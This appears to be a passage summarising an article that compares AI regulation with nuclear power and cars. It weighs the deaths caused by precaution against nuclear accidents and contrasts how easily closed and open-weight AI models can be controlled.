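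By contrast, the builders of nuclear plants included backup systems, and operators trained staff and monitored small failures, partly because people feared a large one. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and the article puts eventual cancer deaths at about 4,000. American coal power killed far more people in 2010 alone. Precaution can therefore lead to deaths as well as expense if it keeps people using a more harmful alternative. An early AI rule could similarly make patients wait longer for a new medicine.

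The article argues that nuclear power is easier to control than many technologies because a small number of skilled organisations run it. The most capable closed AI models are also easier to control in this way, since they come from a few companies that inspectors could visit. But the article also counts broad, poorly defined technological abilities among the hardest risks to manage, and a general-purpose AI model has many such abilities. Open-weight models are harder to control than either nuclear plants or cars. Downloaded copies of a model do not wear out, whereas a government that regulates cars late can require cleaner engines in new cars and wait for the old ones to be scrapped.
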